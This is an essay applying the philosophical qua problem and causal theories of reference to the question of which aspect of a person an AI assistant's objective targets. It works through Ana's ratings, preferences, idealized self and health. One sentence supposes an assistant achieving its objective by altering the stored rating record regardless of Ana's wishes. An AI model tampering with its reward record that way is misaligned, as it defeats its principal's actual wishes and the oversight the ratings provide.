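# Which Aspect of a Person Does an AI's Objective Refer To? The Qua Problem

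## What does it take for an AI's objective to be about a particular person?

An AI system's objective is what the system is trying to bring about. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, often propose the objective of doing what a particular person wants. That person, for whom the system acts, is its principal. Such an objective has to be about the principal in much the way that a name is about its bearer, a relation philosophers call reference.

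An AI's connection to a person does not obviously settle what its objective is about. An assistant may take instructions and ratings from only one woman, but its objective could still concern her as a whole, her brain, her approval at the moment of asking, the preferences she keeps from year to year, or the preferences she would have if she knew more. Philosophers of language call the general difficulty the qua problem (from the Latin for "as"), after work by Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny. It arose within the causal theory of names, which philosophers developed around 1970 against an older theory that explained names by descriptions.

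### Ana and her assistant

Suppose Ana uses an AI assistant. The assistant makes proposals (a menu for the week, a reply to her landlord, a plan for her savings), Ana rates each one from one to five, and the developers train the system on her ratings so that it makes more proposals of the kind she rates highly. Ana is the principal. She is also the source, the individual to whom the training signal traces back causally. Commercial systems learn from many raters, but this example has only one, to avoid the separate question of how to combine different people's wishes.

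"Objective" can mean the goal the developers write down, here a high rating from Ana, or the goal the system acquires in training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, warns against equating the two. He compares training to evolution, which optimized humans for reproductive fitness without making it their goal.

Developers can tie either sort of objective to Ana by writing her name. The system receives an instruction such as "help Ana get what she wants" as text, so any connection between the objective and Ana depends on the word "Ana".

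Ratings connect an objective to a person without using a name. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page on Arbital, a wiki with much material on alignment, gives a similar example in which developers want a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person sets objects in front of the system's camera, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The presses label the cases the developers have in mind. The strawberry causes each press by way of the second person's eyes and judgment. She is only a means of pointing at the strawberry, whereas in Ana's case the developers use her responses to point at Ana herself, or at something about her.

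The remaining tie is inside the system. A capable system uses a model of the world to predict what will happen, and if Ana affects those predictions, the model will contain something that represents her. Developers could try to aim the system directly at that representation. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an online post, describes finding the system's internal concept of the target (the user's intention, for instance), finding the process by which the system searches for plans, and rewiring that process to work toward the concept. This depends on interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal states) that can reliably pick out the right concept, and the post treats those tools as the hard part.

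Ana's assistant might well have all three ties, and they could connect it to different people. If her brother fills in the ratings for a month while the instruction still names her, the training signal connects the assistant to him.

### Reference by description

A theory of reference has to explain what makes the name "Barack Obama" refer to Barack Obama. On the descriptive account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) traces to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker associates with it. Speakers can use different descriptions and still refer to the same person. One person thinks of David Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, while Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband. The account also fits how people clear up confusion. If someone knows two Borises and hears that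 Boris likes to party, they ask which one, and "the former prime minister" answers the question.

Later versions of the description theory replaced the single description with a cluster. Kripke (1980) sets out the cluster theory in *Naming and Necessity* before attacking it. On this theory, a name refers to the one individual who satisfies most of the speaker's beliefs about the bearer, with some beliefs counting more than others. If no single individual does, the name refers to nothing. Kripke grants that a description does determine what some names refer to. For example, the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed most or all of a series of murders.

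The assistant's objective might be tied to Ana by a description, such as "the woman who holds this account and lives at this address". The objective would then be about whoever fits that description, including a new tenant who had taken over the account and the address.

### The arguments from ignorance and error

One objection, the argument from ignorance, is that speakers often refer to a person by name without knowing a description that fits only that person. Kripke suggests that someone in the street, asked who Richard Feynman was, may answer that he was a physicist or something, which fits a great many people. The speaker is still using Feynman's name and can sensibly wonder who Feynman was, which would be hard to explain if the name did not already refer to him. Keith Donnellan, another founder of the causal account, gave the example of a child whose parents wake him during a party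 and introduce him to a guest called Tom. The child later says that Tom is a nice man. The remark is about Tom, even though nothing the child knows separates Tom from other men.

Other speakers do have an identifying description, but it identifies somebody else. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Dedekind discovered them. If so, the descriptive account implies that these people have been talking about Dedekind. Kripke also used to hear that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. According to an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the descriptive account implies that a speaker who believes this refers to Oppenheimer whenever he says "Einstein". Almost nobody accepts that, because the speaker has a false belief about Einstein. This objection is called the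 argument from error.

In Kripke's most famous case of error, which is invented, Gödel stole his incompleteness theorem from a man named Schmidt. In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt (2021) regrets that critics have concentrated on this case, since the everyday cases matter more to the argument and anyone can produce more of them. He considers the argument from ignorance and error about as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy has, and knows of no philosopher who rejects the intuitions behind it. He is committed to the causal account, so his assessment deserves some discount, but the everyday cases support the argument without it.

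Descriptivists have tried several repairs. One is to say that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem, rather than the man who proved it. Kripke objects that this is circular, because people can attribute the theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. P. F. Strawson allowed a speaker's description to rely on someone else's use of the name, as in "the man Jones calls Cicero". But suppose the speaker picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who meant the orator, and now misremembers getting it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. Under Strawson's rule, the speaker is talking about the spy, but Kripke thinks he is plainly talking about the orator.

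Causal descriptivism tries to repair descriptivism by putting the rival causal theory into the description, so that a name refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to the speaker's use of it. Devitt objects that ordinary speakers would then have to know what the right relation is, which even specialists have not worked out. He also argues that if the relation does hold between the name and the bearer, it already explains the reference, so the description adds nothing.

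Speakers can also be ignorant about what words other than names refer to. Most people who use the word "elm" could not pick out an elm in a wood, an example Devitt takes from Hilary Putnam. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argued that language involves a division of labor, in which a few speakers know how to recognize the thing and the rest use the word by cooperating with them.

### Grounding and borrowing

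Kripke's alternative is that a name refers through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about the baby to friends, the friends talk to others, and a speaker far down the chain refers to that person because the chain leads back to the baby. The actual chain determines whom the speaker refers to, even if he has forgotten where he heard the name or has false beliefs about the chain.

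In this account, borrowing is when one speaker acquires a name and its reference from another. Grounding is the event or process that first ties the name to its bearer. Kripke said little about grounding beyond allowing that a speaker might name a thing by pointing at it or describing it. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt (2025) proposes that a speaker grounds a name in an object through the causal link that exists when the object is the focus of her perception. Later encounters ground the name again, so a name in regular use rests on a network of causal chains, and its reference can change if the pattern of groundings changes. Some names, such as "Jack the Ripper", got their reference from a description instead, though later speakers borrow them in the ordinary way.

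Kripke and Devitt differ over what borrowing a name requires. Kripke holds that someone learning a name must intend, at that moment, to use it for the same thing as the person they learn it from. Devitt doesn't require this intention. He treats borrowing as a largely unconscious process that needs no thoughts about language. His version is more favorable to AI, since it is easier to believe that a language model has picked up a name from text than that it formed an intention about the name while doing so.

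Kripke called his account a better picture, not a theory, because a causal chain to a thing is not enough for reference. A chain may lead from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. If someone names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they like the sound, a chain leads from the pet's name back to the emperor, but the name does not refer to him. Kripke did not say in general which kind of chain is the right one.

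Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask how far such ideas apply to machines. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Inspecting the network would show her only weights and arithmetic, and the same program trained on different data could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation. Programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and Cappelen and Dever first suggest that this causal history gives the output its meaning. They also argue that existing theories of this type fit humans too closely, and that philosophers must make them more abstract before applying them to AI.

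Devitt's account of grounding requires someone to perceive Ana, but the assistant receives a number from one to five. Perhaps the developers, who have met Ana, ground the term and the system borrows it from them. Or perhaps a rating itself counts as contact with her, and the theory needs a notion of contact broader than perception.

### Two readings of "what Ana wants"

Even when it is settled that "Ana" refers to Ana, the phrase "what Ana wants" has two readings. A forum post, *De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, illustrates the distinction with Jamal, who says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. He may mean a particular woman he loves, whom he also considers the prettiest. Philosophers call this reading de re ("about the thing"). Or he may want status, and so want to marry whoever is prettiest. They call this reading de dicto ("about what is said").

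Suppose Ana wants a ground-floor flat near her office. On the de re reading, "what Ana wants" refers to the particular things she wants now, including that flat, so an assistant with this objective keeps looking for it after she changes her mind. On the de dicto reading, the phrase refers to whatever she wants at any given time, so if she decides to move to the coast, the assistant stops looking near her office and looks there instead.

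Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, and he intends this de dicto. If the system buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, he still counts it as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants. He concedes that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is even less clear than "trying", and he makes clarifying it part of the alignment problem. The de dicto reading lets the assistant learn what Ana wants, but it does not determine whether a passing impulse or a settled preference counts as a want.

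### Why the causal account appeals to AI designers

A person can refer to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, or while having false beliefs about him. If objectives work like names, developers could direct a system at Ana without first describing her values, which neither they nor Ana could write out in full. The system would start out knowing little about her and learn as it went. Its mistakes would be about Ana and could be corrected, just as a man who believes Einstein invented the atomic bomb can learn that he was wrong about Einstein. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes training examples as attempts to point at a concept, which the system has to find without fixating on the examples themselves. Some alignment researchers conclude that pointing at a person is easier than encoding human values. A causal chain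 leading back to Ana isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the same chain also passes through her mood that morning, her judgment of the proposal and her hand on the rating button.

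## What is the qua problem?

Devitt met the same difficulty in *Designation* (1981), which developed Kripke's picture into a detailed theory of the causal chains that link names to their bearers. He struggled to say what ties a cat's name to the whole animal when the namer has seen only part of her. Kim Sterelny coined the term "qua problem" in his article "Natural Kind Terms" (1983). Devitt and Sterelny then set out the problem together in *Language and Reality* (1987, revised 1999), an introduction to the philosophy of language.

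The problem concerns grounding, and any uncertainty there passes to everyone who later borrows the name.

### Nana, the echidna and Mick Jagger

*The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić, 2019) describes the naming of Devitt's cat, Nana, by someone who was looking at her but may have seen her only as she peered around a corner. The namer would then have seen just a face and perhaps a paw, during a few seconds of a life that lasted years. "Nana" nevertheless refers to the whole cat for as long as she lives. A causal theory has to explain why the name does not refer to her face, or to the cat as she was during those few seconds, which philosophers call a time-slice of her.

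Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, gives an example in which everybody was in the namer's position. For most of history people could see only one side of the Moon, but they had named the whole Moon.

General terms face a version of the problem too. On the causal account, a speaker introduces a word for a natural kind by applying it to a sample, and the word then refers to everything with the same underlying nature as the sample. Devitt and Sterelny's sample is an echidna, a spiny Australian animal. Every echidna is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate, and it shares an underlying nature with the other members of each group. The word "echidna" would also refer to platypuses if the speaker had grounded it in monotremes, and to trout if she had grounded it in vertebrates. Jutronić notes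 that a sample can also belong to groups that aren't natural kinds. A horse is a mammal, but it may also be a pet, and nothing said so far explains why "horse" doesn't refer to pets.

Sterelny later asked the same question about a person, and about a thought instead of a word. In 1990 he asked why his concept of Mick Jagger is a concept of Jagger, and not of Jagger's voice or lips. The example is a good one because many fans know Jagger almost entirely through recordings, so they have extensive causal contact with his voice and have contact with him only through it.

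Sterelny also considered whether simple concepts, such as red, might escape the problem. When a child first acquires the concept of red, it could be a concept of a color, one shade of that color, or a certain intensity of light. He concluded that concepts free of the problem are "decidedly thin on the ground".

### Individual or property, and which one?

According to *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024), Sterelny raised the problem at three separate points in a 1983 article. Suppose someone looks at an orange cat and introduces the new word "zib".

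- **Individual or property.** "Zib" could be a name for this cat, or a word for something about her that other things can share, such as her color or her species.
- **Which individual.** If "zib" names an individual, there are several to choose from. Papic's list for a newborn kitten includes a time-slice of the kitten, the kitten without its hair, and a "space-time worm", which is the kitten's whole life treated as a single object extended in time.
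- **Which property.** If "zib" stands for a property, the cat is a mammal, a feline, soft and orange, and the speaker is in causal contact with all of these properties at once.

Grammar can suggest whether the word is for an individual or a property only because the speaker already has a language that separates names from general terms. In such a language, "Zib" sounds like a name in "this is Zib" and like a general term in "this is a zib". A causal theory of reference can't take that distinction for granted, because it has to explain how words of either sort got their reference.

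Reinikainen prefers the plural "qua problems" because one solution may not exclude all the rival candidates. That seems right. If psychologists established that people always name whole objects, this would explain why "Nana" doesn't refer to an ear, but not why "echidna" doesn't refer to all mammals, since every mammal is a whole object.

In Ana's case, training could give the assistant an objective about Ana, or one about a property she has when she gives a high rating, such as being pleased. Other people can be pleased too, so an assistant with the second objective might satisfy it equally well by pleasing her brother.

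### The argument in steps

Put as an argument against a purely causal theory, the problem looks like this:

1. On a purely causal theory, the namer's causal contact with a thing is all that determines what a new term refers to.
2. A namer in causal contact with a thing is also in contact with parts and time-slices of it, with many of its properties, and with a member of every kind it belongs to.
3. The contact by itself does not favor one of these candidates over the others.
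4. So, on a purely causal theory, nothing determines which candidate the term refers to.
5. But terms such as "Nana" and "echidna" do refer to one candidate and not the others.
6. So a purely causal theory is false, or at least incomplete.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Philosophers who defend a purely causal theory usually attack premise 3, and a skeptic about meaning would reject premise 5.

Repeated contact does not fully solve the problem. If the namer sees Nana's left side on Monday and her right side on Tuesday, the name no longer plausibly refers to her left side, but it could still refer to her outer surface, because the namer saw part of it both times. With kinds, more samples may not help at all, because every echidna is also a mammal. The speaker could rule out "mammal" by refusing to apply the word to a horse, but that refusal is a fact about her beyond her contact with echidnas.

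A causal theory does better when the rival candidate is a different object altogether. Putnam had argued that nothing in a realist's account of reference prevents "Nana" from referring to some unrelated thing. Devitt (1997) replies in *On Determining Reference* with the example of his neighbor's dog, Fido. When someone in the room with Nana thinks "I love that cat", Nana has caused the thought through perception, and the thought leads the person to stroke Nana. Fido plays neither causal role. But this reply doesn't distinguish Nana from her own back, because whoever strokes the cat also strokes the back. Devitt therefore lists the qua problem among those his reply leaves unsolved, and he doubts that causal theories of this historical type can solve it alone.

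### Which link in the chain?

Nana, her ear and her species are all candidates at the same point in the causal chain, where the cat is. Other candidates lie further along it. When someone names Nana, light bounces off her fur and forms an image on the namer's retina, the retina sends signals to the brain, and the namer has a visual experience and then speaks. All of these events help to cause the naming. Papic makes the same point about a man who meets an elephant and introduces a word for it. Every intermediate link between the animal and his utterance is causally relevant to what he says. The question of depth is which link the word refers to. The chain also extends back to Nana's parents, without whom she would not exist.

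Sterelny raised this question about mental representation in 1990. The philosopher Karen Neander took it up in 2017, asking why a perceptual state represents an object in the world rather than a closer link in the causal chain that produces the state.

Settling the question of depth would still leave the other questions open. A theory that explained why words refer to things outside the namer's body, and not to retinal images, would rule out the image of Nana but not her ear, which is also outside the namer's body.

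The chain behind Ana's ratings ends in a number that the system stores. If the assistant's objective referred to that number, the assistant could achieve it by altering the record, whatever Ana thought.

### Why this is not ignorance about what someone meant

People often don't know what a speaker is referring to. If a friend points across a busy street and says "look at that", she may mean the bus or a passenger's hat. There is a fact about which one she means, and asking her is normally enough to find out.

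The qua problem would remain for an observer who knew everything about the contact between Nana and her namer, including the angle, the light and the time of day, because all of that would be the same whether the name referred to the cat or to the visible part of her. If anything settles which one the name refers to, it must be a fact about something other than the contact.

Reinikainen reports that Devitt and Sterelny said explicitly that they were not doubting what "Nana" refers to. Their point was that people can also name a part, a property or a temporal stage of something. Climbers, for instance, name single faces and ridges of a mountain as well as the mountain itself. A theory of reference should therefore explain why a speaker names the whole thing on one occasion and a part of it on another.

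Devitt and Sterelny accept that something in the namer's mind must make the name refer to the whole cat. But they think it doesn't help, by itself, to say that the namer intended to name the whole cat, because an intention is also about something, and we would still have to explain what makes it about the whole cat. Jutronić considers this a serious problem because causal theorists set out to explain intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about things) using only what the natural sciences recognize, and here their explanation seems to depend on intentionality that they have not explained. Devitt and Sterelny's own remedy was to add a description to the causal link, and they later proposed that the biological function of perception might help determine what a name refers to.

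Some philosophers have drawn the more radical conclusion from related puzzles that no fact determines what a speaker means. Jutronić compares the qua problem to the skeptical challenge that Kripke published in 1982, in which a skeptic looks for a fact that makes a speaker mean one thing rather than another and finds none. W. V. Quine had reached a similar result in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. They would assent on the same occasions if the word meant an attached part of a rabbit, because rabbits and their attached parts always appear together. Quine assumed that such dispositions to speak are the only objective facts about meaning, and inferred that nothing determines what the word refers to.

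Devitt agrees that reference would be indeterminate if those were the only facts, but he objects that Quine never argues that they are. Devitt concludes only that a theory that determines reference is hard to find, and he keeps looking for one. The qua problem gives little reason to conclude more than that. It shows that one class of facts is insufficient to determine reference, but not that there are no other facts that could help.

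### A problem for philosophy or for psychology?

In a 2015 footnote, Devitt wondered whether he had been right to spend so much effort on the problem. He wrote that he had "struggled mightily" with it, and that perhaps it was "more for psychology than philosophy". Reinikainen reads him as concluding that the problem is not fundamentally philosophical, which is firmer than Devitt's "perhaps".

The doubt fits Devitt's account of grounding, on which "Nana" refers to the whole cat because the whole cat was the focus of the namer's perception. Why the focus was the cat rather than the part of her that the namer could see still needs explaining, and researchers who study vision and attention seem better placed to do that than philosophers.

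Reinikainen cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's observation that children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle", and that they find it more natural to classify an unfamiliar object at this middle level than at the more general one. This tendency could help explain why a new word for an echidna doesn't end up referring to all mammals, but it wouldn't explain what it is for a child to classify something as a dog.

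Jutronić would accept an answer from science as a full answer. She cites the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who argued in 1984 that if the issue is whether reference is determinate, it is enough to explain how it can be, and that the explanation may be scientific. This seems right for human namers. But a finding about human vision or early word learning would not automatically apply to Ana's assistant, which learned differently. Even if psychologists could fully explain how "Nana" came to refer to a cat, someone would still have to find out what plays the corresponding role in a trained system.

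## Which parts, states and versions of a person could the objective be about?

The rival candidates for what "Nana" refers to were things like an ear, a time-slice and a species. With Ana, the choice matters in practice because the assistant acts on its objective. It might order a different dinner if it aims at her approval tonight than if it aims at what she has wanted for years. Five candidates cover most of what designers might have in mind: the whole person, her brain, her momentary approval, her stable preferences and her idealized self.

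These are different sorts of thing. On the everyday view, Ana as a whole person is an organism, and her brain is part of that organism. Her momentary approval is an event. She reads a proposal, likes it and taps five, and the event is over within minutes. Her stable preferences are dispositions, or tendencies to choose and endorse certain things whatever her mood. She has them even while she is asleep, just as a glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard. Her idealized self is a hypothetical person, the one she would be with better information, better reasoning or more time to reflect.

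### Bearer and standard

If the developers decide that the objective is about the whole of Ana, including her body, the assistant still can't rank two dinners, because nobody has specified what counts as treating her well. If they decide instead that the objective is about approval, the assistant still needs to know whose approval matters, Ana's or her brother's.

An objective needs a bearer, which is the entity it concerns, and a standard, which is the feature of that entity that determines whether the objective is met. The bearer could be the whole person or the brain. The standard could be the person's approval, stable preferences or idealized self. The phrase "what Ana wants" names the bearer but doesn't specify the standard.

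The idealized self is a person of a sort, but she is not a third bearer, because this hypothetical Ana only judges the dinner that the actual Ana will eat.

Changing the bearer can change what an AI should do even if the standard stays fixed. Suppose an assistant's objective is to keep Ana alive. After an accident, surgeons remove her cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which thinking depends, and keep it working in a vat. Her brain stem keeps the rest of her breathing in a hospital bed. The assistant should protect the patient in the bed if the bearer is the organism, but the cerebrum in the vat if the bearer is the part of her that thinks.

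### Is Ana an animal?

Philosophers of personal identity disagree about which of the two would be Ana. Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism, or animal. Its main modern defenders put it forward from about 1990, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they still appear to be in the minority. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, concedes that the view is deeply unpopular. His case for it is the thinking-animal argument, which for Ana runs as follows:

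1. There is a human animal sitting in Ana's chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Ana is the only thinking being in the chair.
4. So Ana is that animal.

Rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting a premise, and each premise is hard to give up. The animal is plainly there, and it has a working brain. Olson (2015) argues in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* that if the animal still couldn't think, being a living organism would have to rule out being conscious. If the animal and Ana both think, there are two thinkers, not the one everyone assumed. Ana could never find out which of them she was, because the other would be just as convinced of being Ana.

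Derek Parfit rejected animalism and held that Ana is the part of the animal that does the thinking. One of his reasons is a thought experiment in which surgeons move Ana's brain into another woman's empty skull. The patient wakes with Ana's memories and plans, and most people judge that she is Ana, but animalism implies that Ana is the body left without a brain. A cerebrum that thinks in a vat would also be a problem for animalists, because it would be a person but not an organism. They have trouble explaining where that person came from, since surgeons don't seem able to create someone by cutting tissue away.

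Parfit also argued that the thinking-animal argument raises a problem for animalists themselves. If Ana's brain could think in a vat, it can presumably think in her head, so animalism also implies two thinkers, the animal and its brain. He answered that only one thing thinks in the strict sense, and the animal thinks by having that thing as a part, much as, in Olson's comparison, a locomotive is powerful because of its engine. Premise 2 is then true only in a loose sense.

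Parfit believed that many people already think this way, and he cited Nancy Cruzan's gravestone. Her cerebrum stopped working in 1983, and a feeding tube kept her body alive until 1990. On the stone, her parents marked the first date as the day she departed and the second as the day she was at peace.

Olson replies by asking whether the thinking part of the animal is the head, the brain or some region of the brain. Parfit presumably needs a rule that the thinker consists of whatever is directly involved in thinking. But Ana can't think without oxygen in her blood, so her heart and lungs are involved too, and Olson sees no principled way to call their involvement indirect. He raises the same doubt about walking. Someone who believes in a strict "walking part" of Ana has to decide whether it includes her swinging arms or her toenails.

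A sharp line would also cause problems. Different neurons may be at work when Ana pictures a face and when she tries to recall the matching name. By Parfit's rule, one part of her would only imagine and another would only remember. Parfit also can't simply say that Ana is her brain, because her brain could be kept in a jar of formaldehyde, and on his account of survival Ana would then no longer exist.

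Olson grants that every material thing has fuzzy edges, but he believes the part of a person that thinks lacks even a rough boundary. That seems too strong, since toenails are plainly less involved in thinking than the cortex is. Still, he has shown that "the part of Ana that thinks" doesn't single out one candidate, just as looking at Nana didn't.

Developers could build an assistant that orders dinner without settling this dispute. Parfit accepted that the thinking part feels sensations throughout the body, so his view doesn't justify ignoring Ana's stomach. Animalism, likewise, doesn't imply that the assistant should promote whatever keeps the organism alive. Whether the bearer is the organism or the thinking part matters most in cases like the hospital bed, where the two have different fates.

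### Interests the brain does not represent

There can also be a gap between body and brain in a healthy person. Ana's body regulates her blood sugar and destroys cells that might become cancers, and she isn't aware of either. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that alignment research overlooks such bodily processes because it focuses on the preferences people state or show in their choices.

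Miller starts from a thermostat, which feels nothing but has a goal in a minimal sense, which is to hold a room near a set temperature. He reasons that the mechanisms that keep blood sugar and body temperature within limits have goals in the same sense, supplied by evolution instead of a designer. An assistant can't find out about these goals by asking, because organs can't answer questions. It would need medicine and evolutionary biology.

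Miller's examples range from a person who wants doughnuts when leafy greens would be better for her body to a teenager with anorexia who says she shouldn't eat today while her heart is close to failing. He concludes that keeping bodies safe comes first, but he also describes cases in which the brain's values might take priority, such as that of a dying patient who has refused further treatment in a living will.

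Facts about Ana's body can surely matter a great deal to her even though nothing in her brain represents them, and this counts against any assistant that relies only on what she says or chooses. The thermostat example gives little support to the separate claim that the body has values of its own, which can compete with hers. Few people would think they had wronged a thermostat by switching it off, so having a goal in this minimal sense doesn't show that anyone ought to serve that goal. The living will example also counts against the second claim, because the patient in that case knows what her body is doing and most people would still let her decide.

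Even on the weaker claim, Miller's argument adds a possible standard, bodily health, which an assistant could apply without consulting any of Ana's attitudes.

### Six things an assistant could follow

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up a longer list of standards in 2020, mainly for cases with one person and one AI system. Each standard is meant to fix a problem with the one before it.

An assistant could follow Ana's instructions, but it may take them too literally, as happened when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could instead follow her intentions, meaning what she has in mind when she gives the instruction. But an intention can rest on a mistake, and Ana can't form a new one for each decision a fast system has to make.

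The next possibility is her revealed preferences, the ones she shows by what she does. Behavior is observable, but it gives little evidence of what she would want in rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance, and someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want very little.

Gabriel therefore considers informed preferences, or what Ana would want if she were rational and knew the facts. To use them, developers have to correct the preferences they observe and justify each correction. Well-informed people can also still want to hurt themselves or others. An assistant could instead serve her interests, the things that are good for her whether or not she wants them, such as health, shelter and close relationships. Even then it might do something wrong on her behalf, since stealing can be in a person's interest.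 The last item is values, where the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. Gabriel prefers principles of this kind, chosen by a fair procedure, because they can incorporate the other items.

Gabriel's list and the five candidates overlap only partly. Informed preferences are one way to specify the idealized self, and bodily health is one of Ana's interests. Gabriel has no separate entry for momentary approval. Ana can approve of a plan that she neither asked for nor had in mind, and she can give a salad five stars and then eat crisps. The values on his list may not be an aspect of Ana at all, because they can be a society's principles.

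Revealed preferences also differ from stable ones, which a person is disposed to endorse as well as act on. Someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't has a revealed preference for smoking, but not a stable one in this sense. IEAI (2026), a research brief from Munich, describes alignment methods as still focused on revealed preferences, which it contrasts with the "ideal" preferences of someone rational and informed.

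A common way to infer preferences from behavior shows how the difference gets lost. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the model, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to

exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the expected utility of the choice (how good its results are for her, on average) and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses what is best for her. For two dinners, the model gives

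P(takeaway) / P(pasta) = exp(β × [U(takeaway) − U(pasta)]).

Say Ana picks the takeaway on four Fridays out of five. The ratio is 4, so β times the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. For any positive β, the model gives the takeaway the higher utility. It can treat an occasional lapse as random noise, but a craving that comes every Friday pushes her choices in the same direction each time, so the model counts it as a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that people depart from their best option in systematic ways, which noise can't capture. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that favoring simpler models of human decisions doesn't rule out even the hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

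They object more broadly to the idea that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, because it is unclear what this requires when the preferences change or conflict across contexts. They would rather hold a general assistant to the standard of a good assistant, which comes from its role. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) also look beyond the user, and argue that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Both proposals may be sound, but both leave a choice among Ana's own features. A good human assistant ordering dinner for her still has to decide how much weight to give tonight's craving.

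### Four dinners

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to arrange dinner tonight. She craves something salty from the noodle place, but for years she has wanted to lower her blood pressure, and she knows that salt raises it. She also has an undiagnosed wheat intolerance that neither she nor the assistant knows about. She hasn't spoken to her brother since they quarreled, but if she thought it over properly, she would most want to eat with him tonight.

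The assistant can arrange four dinners. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Dinner | Momentary approval | Stable preferences | Idealized self | Bodily health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salty wheat noodles, delivered | **9** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-salt pasta with vegetables | 5 | **8** | 4 | 4 |
| Low-salt fish with rice | 4 | 7 | 6 | **9** |
| Stew at her brother's flat | 2 | 4 | **9** | 5 |

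A different meal comes first on each standard. The noodles come first on approval, because Ana wants them now. The pasta suits the aim she has had for years, and she has always liked pasta a little better than fish. The fish is best for her body, since it has little salt and no wheat. At her best informed and most reflective, Ana would choose her brother's stew. He thickens it with flour, but she would put up with a bad stomach to see him.

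The standards diverge for different reasons, so no single remedy would reconcile them. Ana already knows about her blood pressure, and the assistant might get her to choose the pasta by asking what she will be glad tomorrow that she ate. But no question about her wishes can reveal whether the pasta or the fish is better for her health, because she doesn't know about her wheat intolerance. With her brother, she knows the relevant facts but hasn't thought them through.

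An assistant unsure of the standard might add up the scores in each row. The fish would win with 26 points, ahead of the pasta with 21, the stew with 20 and the noodles with 16. But a total is one more standard, and someone has to choose its weights. Simple addition assumes that a point of approval is worth exactly as much as a point of health, and nothing about Ana makes that true. If the developers gave the idealized self three times the weight of each other standard, the stew and the fish would tie at 38.

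### An evening without a conflict

The following Tuesday is simpler. Ana has no cravings, and her brother is abroad. The assistant can propose the lentil soup she often makes, which has little salt and no wheat, or the rest of Friday's noodles, now stale. She likes the idea of soup as soon as she sees it. The soup also fits what she has wanted for years, she would choose it if she knew about the wheat, and it is better for her body. It is the better option whether Ana is an animal or the thinking part of one.

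She gives the proposal a five, which fits all of these standards equally well. If most of her evenings are like this, the assistant could serve her well for months before its developers had any evidence of which standard it was following.

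## Can the causal link by itself pick one of them?

Ana's five for the lentil soup fits every candidate standard equally well, but a standard can fit a rating without having caused it. If only one of the candidates made her tap five, perhaps the assistant's objective is about that one. Philosophers who defend a purely causal theory argue similarly about names. They deny that a namer's contact with a thing favors no candidate over the others, because things affect people through some of their features and not others.

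### How a cause can favor one property

Suppose someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker, and the beaker breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Max Deutsch (2021) uses this difference between a cause's properties to argue that the qua problem is an illusion. In Papic's example, a man named Adam meets an elephant and says "I dub this an 'elephant'." The animal is also gray, loud and a mammal, but Deutsch holds that Adam spoke as he did because it was an elephant, so the word refers to elephants. Deutsch finds this no more mysterious than the beaker breaking because of the liquid's heat.

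Deutsch accepts that Adam has to want to name something, but denies that he needs any particular idea of what he is naming, so the theory can allow for a lot of ignorance and error. If kangaroos turned out to be angels, people would still have been referring to them. An objective grounded in this way could be about Ana's stable preferences even if neither the developers nor the assistant had ever thought of them in those terms.

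The beaker example comes from Richard Miller, who in 1992 gave a more detailed account of what the sample has to cause. According to Jutronić, his account grew out of Sterelny's earlier proposal that anyone who grounds a term in a kind needs a reliable ability to tell its members from other things. Miller objected that someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food. He therefore added a condition on how the speaker acquires the ability. Contact with a sample *x* grounds a term in the kind *Q* if *x*, as a *Q*, causes the speaker to acquire a reliable ability to recognize *Q*s.

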